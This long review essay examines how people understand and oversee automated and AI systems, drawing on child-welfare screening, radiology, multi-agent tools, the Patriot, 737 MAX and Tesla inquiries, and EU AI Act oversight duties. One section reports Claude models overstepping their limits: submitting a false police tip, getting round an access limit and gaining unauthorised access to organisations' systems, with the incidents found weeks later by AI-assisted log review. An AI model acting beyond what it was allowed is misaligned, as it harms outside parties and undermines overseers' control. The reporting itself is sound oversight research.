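Screeners mainly disagreed with the tool because of things they had learned on the phone. For example, separated parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. Each report can raise the score, but a screener who has spoken to the family may realise that the reports are about the dispute. In another case, the score included a father's record, although the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In the other direction, staff once sent a low-scoring case for investigation because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative on whom the tool had no data.

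These are "broken legs" in Meehl's sense, facts that a formula cannot take into account. In many laboratory experiments, the AI has all the information the person has, and often more. Kawakami and colleagues warn that such experiments may overstate how well AI would perform relative to people in an office like this one.

The interviewers could not check how often the screeners' explanations were right. Workers described cases in which they thought the tool had missed something, and people tend to remember the cases that make them look wise. A screener who attributes a report to a custody dispute may be wrong, and the child may be in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures on services give some reassurance, but they come from the tool's first 17 months, and the county had revised the tool by the time of the interviews.

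The tool predicted events over the next two years, such as a child's removal from home, while screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager who skips school and gets a high score because of the family's long history with public services. The score may be a good prediction, but it does not show that skipping school puts the teenager in danger. Another worker pointed out that only the county can remove children, so opening an investigation makes the predicted removal more likely.

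The county had wanted the tool to supplement the screeners' judgment with a longer-term view. Some workers liked this idea but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with an allegation about last night. They found mid-range scores especially hard to use and generally disregarded them. An experiment that scored these workers on how well they predicted removals would have tested them on a task they were not doing.

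### Agreeing without trusting

Some staff in Allegheny County agreed with an AI tool's scores without believing them, whereas experiments on reliance mostly treat agreement as a sign of trust. An analytics team tracked how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and staff had the impression that there was an unspoken limit. They also had to write an explanation for each override. When they used these explanations to report possible mistakes in the tool, the replies usually explained why the score was right, and some staff gave up.

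A supervisor may fully understand the tool and still send a case for investigation to avoid criticism. From the records alone, that decision would look just like overreliance, but a better explanation of the score would not have solved the problem.

Watching people work also revealed things the interviews missed. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. A researcher then watched the same person switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, although the score was too low to make an investigation mandatory. Other workers who say they ignore the tool may also be mistaken, but the researchers saw only seven screeners' recommendations and 14 supervisors' decisions that involved the tool, too few to estimate how often this happens.

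Workers also said they discussed the tool's behaviour less than they used to, and thought they disagreed with it less often. Long experience with a system does not necessarily improve people's understanding of it, because they may stop asking questions when their questions produce no results.

The tool's developers, by contrast, see it as an example of human-centred design and give the agency's leaders some of the credit, according to an article summarised in *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, from the New Zealand research centre CSDA. Both groups of researchers praise the county for its unusual openness with outsiders, but it was less open with the people who used the tool every day.

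### Three radiology departments

People in the same organisation can treat similar systems very differently. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019, and watched 40 radiologists at work for more than 500 hours. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and a third used hand X-rays to assess the maturity of children's bones.

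In all three departments, radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's. The AI gave no reasons and disagreed with them more than half the time. This made them less certain, at least at first, and what they did next depended on the department.

Lebovitz and colleagues studied lung radiologists whose AI tool circled possible nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. When it circled something the radiologists had not flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared the spot with older scans. The researchers call these checks "AI interrogation practices". When the tool circled three spots that one radiologist had not flagged, the radiologist rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

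The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They read more than 100 patients' scans a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Years of use had taught them that the AI often marked harmless scars and calcium deposits, so they expected to gain little by looking closely. A few found the AI useful for very dense breast tissue.

The radiologists who judged bone age were keen on their AI when it arrived, but they rarely changed an answer because of it. They compared each X-ray with a book of standard images for ages typically a year apart. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and they could not see how anyone could be so precise. When it disagreed with them, they could only recheck the same X-ray against the same book. The software could have shown which parts of the hand had most influenced its answer, but the hospital had not installed that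 feature.

Fok and Weld's argument about verification explains part of this. Radiologists can check a circled area on a CT scan by looking at it again in many ways, but a bone age gives them nothing to check. The marks on a mammogram also show where to look, yet the breast radiologists ignored most of them, so time pressure and their memory of false alarms probably mattered too. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest similar reasons, but their study covered only three departments, which differed in many ways, so it can't show which reason mattered most.

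Questioning the AI took time. Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists in all three departments spend extra time because of the AI, even on simple cases, though they did not measure it in minutes. As a hypothetical example, another 30 seconds on each of 100 patients would add 50 minutes to a breast radiologist's day. A hospital that buys AI to save time may therefore discourage the checking that makes the AI useful.

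The lung radiologists thought the time was well spent. When the AI was unavailable one afternoon, one of them messaged and phoned a technician, worked on another case while waiting, and only reluctantly finished the report without it. The researchers did not have the patients' long-term results, so it is not known whether the AI improved the lung department's diagnoses. The breast radiologists might have been right to ignore their AI. Such fieldwork can show that people engage with an output, but usually not that they reach better answers.

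AI has improved since then. Knowable Magazine reports that it now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, which would make dismissing its marks without looking more harmful. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for a clear division of work between radiologists and AI. This could spare radiologists from reconciling two opinions on every scan, but they would see less of the AI's work and have fewer chances to learn where it fails.

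### Working with several agents

The screeners and radiologists received one score or mark at a time. Some people now use several AI agents that pass work to each other, so they don't see most of what happens. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built and used such systems for tasks such as writing release notes and checking suspicious emails.

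Many participants pictured the agents as a team of specialists. One person compared them to the electricians, plumbers and carpenters on a building site, and also to a company whose front office deals with the customer while a back office does the work. Others thought of the agents as software components, each doing one small, predictable job.

Both pictures are useful in that they would lead a person to split a large task into parts, which the interviewees found made success more likely. But both can mislead. An agent may build on another agent's mistake, whereas a carpenter who finds a wall in the wrong place will usually say so. Agents can also be unpredictable, unlike a software component, which normally gives the same output for the same input. The interviewees had seen agents pass on errors and get stuck in loops, exchanging messages without making progress.

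If five agents work in a chain, each does its part correctly 90% of the time, and none can recover from an earlier mistake, the chain succeeds only about 59% of the time. A person who has checked each agent separately and found it fairly reliable could be surprised by how often the team fails.

The interviewees wanted to see how the agents affected each other. One suggested a display like a group chat, or a diagram of how information moves between agents. Another wanted to know what information each agent had retrieved and why it had made its decisions. An explanation of the final output would not provide these details, because a mistake may have happened several steps earlier. But a full record of the agents' conversation could be too long for anyone to read.

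The people interviewed were unusually knowledgeable users. They all worked for one company, as did most of the researchers, and had used only prototypes or internal tools. Ordinary users probably have a vaguer idea of what the agents are doing. The interviews also can't show whether people who understand the agents better get better results, since nobody compared users' understanding with their results.

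### Briefing an agent as against a colleague

People's beliefs about a system also show in how they give it instructions. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. Nobody carried out the projects, so this was not fieldwork, but the participants drew on their own experience with agents.

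Participants gave the human colleague a "compass", explaining the goal and why it mattered but not how to reach it. They gave the AI "railway tracks", with detailed steps, background documents and rules about when to stop. One participant's brief for the AI included everything in the human version and also required daily reports on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. This participant expected that an AI would otherwise "just steamroll right ahead".

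The briefs show that participants had a fairly detailed mental model of the AI. They expected it to follow instructions literally but miss their purpose, and to know a great deal in general but little about the participants' own work. They also thought it could read any amount of material, so they gave it far more than they would ask a busy colleague to read. Their ideal AI would question unclear goals before starting, as a good colleague would, but would not need them to motivate it.

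Petridis and colleagues did not test whether these beliefs were true, and participants may have little chance to find out. People can reword a request and try again when a chatbot answers in seconds, but an agent may work for hours or days, so they try to prevent every mistake in advance. If the agent then succeeds, they can't tell whether it needed all those instructions. Norman's calculator users, who pressed "clear" several times, likewise couldn't tell whether the extra presses were necessary.

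Pressing a button a few extra times takes almost no effort, but long briefs take time to write, and rigid instructions can stop an agent from finding a better approach. An organisation could test whether long, rigid briefs help by giving the same agent both these and shorter, looser ones for a sample of projects, then having someone judge the results without knowing which brief produced them. It would have to repeat the test whenever the agent changed.

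## Accident and incident inquiries

Accident inquiries cover events that fieldworkers, who mostly observe ordinary days, rarely see. Investigators may spend a year or more reconstructing a few minutes from flight recorders, radar logs and witness statements. Their reports include some of the most detailed accounts of what operators knew about an automated system and what they could see when it failed.

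The older inquiries mostly concern conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and learns little or nothing from data. Researchers who study human–machine teams still draw on these cases because the operators, much like people overseeing an AI system, had to watch a machine that was usually right, notice when it was wrong and intervene in time. Their job may even have been easier, since an engineer can trace exactly why a conventional system acted as it did.

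Operators may not know how a system behaves in general, may misread what it is doing now, or may work it out too late. The distinction matters because more time won't help pilots who have never heard of the function that is moving their aircraft, and better training may not help a crew with only seconds to act.

### Two aircraft classified as missiles

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

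One was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It relied partly on the flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat.

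The computer also took account of whether an aircraft replied to a coded radio signal used to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

MIT Technology Review reports that Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The crew saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They read the icon correctly, but the computers' classification was wrong, and the icon did not show how loosely the criteria fit. Other evidence might have made the crew doubt the classification, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they could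 not see which aircraft were flying where in the wider area.

The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on the system's human side, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source gives the basis for its figure. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms, so even a full minute to check would have been of limited use.

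The Register (2004) reports that Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April as it returned to its aircraft carrier. Hawley reports that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The public findings contain much less about what this Patriot crew saw, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked knowledge or time.

The inquiries explained the Tornado's loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the crew's training and the battery's isolation.

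The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the whole system and found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which this war did not involve. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile (an invented figure), there would have been about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and an icon that crews had learned to trust would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft.

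### What the testers knew

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's team how the Army had got into this position. The team found that earlier tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify what it tracked. The developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the crews' training and tactics did not account for it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although others in the same organisation knew that it could.

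Hawley reports that developers expected operators to compensate for the classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". Crews became quick at the routines, and because their evaluators measured little else, crews and commanders took this speed for readiness. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

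Warning the crews about the errors might have made them more careful, but they would still have had to work out which of the tracks labelled as missiles were really aircraft. A doctor who knows that most of a diagnostic aid's marks are false has the same difficulty. The Army therefore also needed to give crews better information about each track. After the war it tried a new coordination centre, meant to provide a fuller picture of the airspace to the people who decide whether to fire.

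When the Army tested this centre and new software in 2006, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The crews had completed their training events but had not reached the required level of performance. Hawley also objects to the testers' reliance on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know". The prediction experiments support his objection, since people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they could predict a system.

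Hawley is a human-factors specialist, so he may be inclined to find human-factors causes. But he also criticizes his own profession, whose assessments over 20 years had missed the problem. He says the problem lasted partly because Army rules required the developer to produce a plan to fix any hardware fault exposed by a test, but didn't require anyone to produce a plan when a test showed that crews were poorly trained.

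### A function missing from the pilots' manuals

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had given the MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one sensor at a time. A pilot could stop it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds later. With the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

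Boeing assumed that pilots could deal with an MCAS failure without knowing about the system. Boeing expected them to see the tail moving on its own and follow an existing procedure, which included switching off the tail's electric motor. The safety assessment assumed they would respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

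The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that when Boeing tested the assumption, it simulated MCAS moving the tail by mistake but not the sensor failure that would cause it. On both accident flights, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots had to recognize the tail's movement amid several alarms, some of which pointed to other problems.

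The Lion Air aircraft had had the same fault the evening before. That crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the motor and flew on to Jakarta. They did not know that MCAS existed, so Boeing's assumption was not absurd. But they did not record everything that had happened in the aircraft's log, and the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly and lost control.

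That flight lasted over ten minutes, so the crew did not simply run out of time. They did not know about MCAS, and its effects were easy to misread. It moved the tail in bursts, whereas pilots might expect a runaway motor to run continuously, and another system on the 737 often moves the tail in normal flight. The captain responded correctly to each burst but did not identify the cause.

The Ethiopian crew, by contrast, knew something about the function. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had described the symptoms to pilots and reminded them of the procedure. The crew identified the trouble and switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's backup wheel by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They crashed about six minutes after take-off.

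Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused on MCAS and on what Boeing had failed to tell pilots. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report gave too little attention to how the crew had flown the aircraft, including how they controlled its speed.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once for each high reading, and pilots received simulator training on it. The aircraft's record since then can't show how much the training has helped, because MCAS also became safer.

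### A driver who knew where the car went wrong

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X crashed into a concrete barrier on a highway in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Unlike Patriot and MCAS, Autopilot used software that had learned to recognise images. The NTSB concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered out of the lane into the area in front of the barrier. The car then accelerated towards the cruising speed the driver had set. It gave no collision warning and did not brake.

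The driver had told his wife and a friend that Autopilot had veered towards this same barrier before. He therefore knew the car's error boundary unusually precisely, down to the stretch of road. On the day, he was probably not looking, so he does not seem to have misread what the car was doing. Phone records showed that he had been playing a game, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds.

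An attentive driver can steer back into the lane within six seconds, but someone who has to look up from a phone and work out what has gone wrong may need longer. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It added that the car monitored his attention poorly because it mainly sensed force on the steering wheel.

The people who tested Rismani and colleagues' writing assistant also knew it made mistakes but stopped checking for them. Knowing about a fault helps only if the person is watching and remembers the fault at the right moment.

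### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can't automate everything, so they leave people an arbitrary collection of jobs, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Designers also make errors, which the operators have to handle.

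These leftover jobs are hard to do well. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and automation removes that practice. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

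Even motivated people struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour when monitoring a display where little happens. If designers chose the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can hardly check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice at dealing with failures.

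The Patriot case fits several of these points. Hawley found that designers had expected operators to "take care of" whatever the system could not handle, without working out what that would be. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that described some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft as "atrophied". But the briefing gives a slightly different reason from Bainbridge's. The officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, which could have eroded those skills even without much automation.

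The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado were watching the screen and responded to what it showed, but they had no good way to check it. That explains more about the accident than the difficulty of watching a screen does, although the general who commissioned Hawley's work was worried about a "lack of vigilance".

Boeing made an error in designing the 737 MAX and left pilots to catch it, much as Bainbridge described. But these pilots were not passive monitors, because MCAS worked only while they were flying by hand. The Lion Air pilots also did not know about MCAS, whereas Bainbridge wrote about operators who know what they are supervising.

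The car crash is the best example of how hard it is to monitor automation, but it is the weakest evidence of fading skill, since any driver can steer round a barrier. Bainbridge's paper makes several separate claims, which are more useful to a designer before an accident than afterwards, when it is easy to pick whichever one fits. The designer can use them to ask what the operator will have to do, how often they will have practised it, and what they will be able to see.

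### Finding out weeks or months later

Unlike the crews, pilots and driver, who were all present when things went wrong, people who give work to AI agents may not be watching. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases where its Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, such as submitting a form or getting round a limit on access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

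In one case, a model submitted a form to a police website on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about ten weeks later, according to a White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

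Anthropic had been searching its records for more serious incidents since the summer. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, said that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. A follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that staff had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, for relevant ones, but the search missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator, and then found a fourth incident, from January.

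They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each of those would need more than 380 working years. The staff therefore had to rely on one AI system to find out what others had done, and any incident it missed could still be in the records.

These delays are hard to classify as missing knowledge, misreading or lack of time, because a record of each action existed soon after it happened but nobody had read it. A clearer explanation of what the model was doing would have made no difference until someone read the record. The dates come largely from the company's own account, and no outside inquiry comparable to the RAF's or the NTSB's has checked them.

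### Missing comparisons and hindsight

Investigators study accidents, so they can't calculate how often understanding the system prevents one. If operators misunderstood the system in nine of ten accidents, but also misunderstand it on 90% of uneventful days, their misunderstanding doesn't distinguish the accidents from the uneventful days. To find out whether misunderstanding raises the risk, researchers would need to test the understanding of many operators who had no accident. Airlines and armed forces seldom collect such data.

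Near misses would be useful evidence, but most are poorly documented. The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash is a rare exception, and investigators studied it closely only because the crash involved the same aircraft. Other crews may have caught similar failures in other systems without anyone recording how they did it.

Investigators also have to judge what would have happened if circumstances had been different. The RAF board thought that a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado. That opinion is reasonable, but no one could test it. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

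Hindsight makes these judgements harder. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Investigators always know the outcome, so a warning that mattered seems obvious when they find it in an old test report, but the people who first read it probably had many other warnings to consider.

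Hawley says his team tried to avoid hindsight bias, but he also says the general wanted to know how the shootings had become "almost inevitable". The phrase has some basis in arithmetic, because the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to occur eventually, though nobody could have predicted which crew would face it.

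Knowing the outcome also affects what people count as a mistake. American crews fired at nine real missiles during the war, and the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Those crews had much the same training and the same habit of trusting the screen as the crew that shot down the Tornado. Some of them may have understood the system no better, but no inquiry examined their understanding because their targets turned out to be missiles.

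## What laws and official principles require people to understand

The US Army expected Patriot crews to catch errors that nobody had warned them about, and Boeing expected pilots to counteract a function that their manuals didn't mention. Recent AI laws are meant to prevent this by requiring suppliers to describe their systems' limits and organisations to put competent people in charge. The most detailed rules are European. Official principles elsewhere, including those for armed forces, are shorter and less specific.

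### "Human-centred" in official texts

Shneiderman used "human-centred" for designs that amplify what people can do, but governments use it more for rights and control. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that include "human-centred values and fairness". The principles are a political commitment and are not enforced by courts. Under the transparency principle, those who build and run AI should foster a general understanding of what it can and cannot do and, where feasible and useful, give people affected by an output plain information about what led to it.

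A month earlier, an expert group set up by the European Commission had published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The first of their seven requirements is human agency and oversight, under which users should have the knowledge and tools to understand AI systems "to a satisfactory degree", though the guidelines do not define "satisfactory".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, turned many of these ideas into law. One of its aims is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI". This aim has legal force only through the Act's specific duties, so selling a system that isn't human-centric is not in itself an offence.

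### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used for a listed purpose, such as credit scoring or hiring. Others are regulated products, such as some diagnostic aids sold as medical devices, or safety parts of such products. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

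A coding agent doing ordinary programming would not usually count as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not protect an air-defence crew or the aircraft they watch.

The main duties were to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new dates.

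| Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Explaining individual decisions | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| Information, oversight and competent overseers, for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a model is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the supplier can keep selling new copies. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic aid in 2029 that never had to meet the oversight rules. Suppliers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

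The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties for products where other safety law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which. These products could include medical devices, so it is not yet certain how much of the Act's wording on oversight will apply to the doctor with the diagnostic aid.

### What suppliers have to disclose

The European Commission publishes the current wording of the main provisions in *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*. The Omnibus did not amend any of them.

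Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier must provide clear instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If a supplier knows that its diagnostic aid is less accurate on dense tissue, the instructions must include that. Deployers are therefore given information about the error boundary, which people in most laboratory experiments had to work out for themselves.

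The requirements on explanations are weaker. Four of the seven items on a system's characteristics and performance apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". They include how well the system works for particular groups of people, what it can do to explain its outputs, and how to interpret those outputs. A supplier whose system offers no explanations does not clearly breach the article, provided deployers can interpret the outputs in some other way.

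Accurate instructions can still omit information a user needs to interpret an output. A doctor who has a diagnostic aid's accuracy figures may not know what share of its marks are right, because that also depends on how many patients have cancer. Article 13 does not expressly require the supplier to calculate this share, and the supplier may not know the figure for a particular hospital. Hullman and colleagues found the same gap in many experiments.

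The instructions also go to the deployer, which is an organisation. Allegheny County knew how its risk score worked and kept this from the screeners. A European authority using a high-risk system would find it harder to justify withholding that information, because other articles concern the people who oversee the system.

### What overseers have to be able to do

Under Article 14, the supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to:

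- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people may rely on its outputs too much
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The law treats understanding a system's function and understanding its outputs as separate abilities. It also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute.

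Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to enable overseers to understand the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it does not require anyone to show that a particular overseer understands it. A supplier could meet this requirement by giving a hospital excellent manuals and displays, even if the doctors never read them.

It is also unclear what interpreting an output correctly involves. It could mean knowing what the output stands for. A page of training could teach a screener in Allegheny County what a score of 17 measured. Or it could mean judging whether 17 is the right score for a particular family. That is much harder, and in experiments, explanations have done little to help people do it.

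The wording of the list fits the easier meaning better. But under Article 14, oversight is also meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who knows what a score means but never notices a wrong one will prevent few of those risks, so a regulator who cares about that purpose will want evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

Requiring awareness of automation bias has a similar weakness. Users of Rismani and colleagues' writing assistant noticed that it made mistakes but still accepted some of them. A supplier could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with an on-screen warning that nobody acts on.

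For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act also requires two competent people to each verify a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of false matches independently, together they miss 4%, but if they both miss nearly all the same ones, together they still miss nearly 20%.

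### Competent overseers and AI literacy

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The article also requires "authority" and "support", which matter as much as competence. If staff believe there is an unspoken limit on overrides, as some did in Allegheny County, the deployer has arguably not given them the required authority.

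Organisations may not be ready to prove that they meet these requirements. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not what that person knows or whether they have time to look.

The AI literacy duty is broader because it covers all providers and deployers, whatever the risk. The original Article 4 required them to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of literacy among their staff. The European Union's amended text requires them to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The stated reasons for the change are that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on small ones.

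A software company whose programmers use coding agents has to do something to help them understand AI, but no individual programmer is required to understand it. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" competence once Article 26 starts to apply.

Other duties require only notice. Under Article 26, employers have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and many deployers have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. The notice doesn't have to include an explanation of what the system did.

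### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

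A deployer has to know what role the AI played before it can explain it. People can be wrong about how much a score influences them, as one Allegheny screener was, so a deployer that asked its staff could pass on an honest but wrong answer. Recording people's judgements before and after they see the output, as two-step experiments do, would give better evidence.

The date when the Article 86 right starts to apply is also uncertain. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not apply to these systems before then. A court may have to settle this.

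An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk, and she wanted to know why.

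The court held that the company behind the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different could be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her rights against the company's.

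That suggestion resembles Miller's contrastive explanations. It gives people something they can use, but it also leaves the company some choice about which factors to mention. In the earlier bank example, suppose the applicant would have got the loan with either a longer credit history or an address in another neighbourhood. The bank could truthfully mention only the credit history, and the applicant would fully understand the explanation but miss the best ground for a complaint. The court's insistence on the principles *actually applied* gives some protection against this, if someone can check which principles those were.

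The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. This standard is more demanding than requiring a clear text, and easier to test. Researchers could give people explanations of decisions, some of which contain a mistake, and count how many people find something worth challenging.

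### Guidance and draft standards

Suppliers and deployers need to know what would satisfy an inspector, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on their duties. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the duties to later guidelines.

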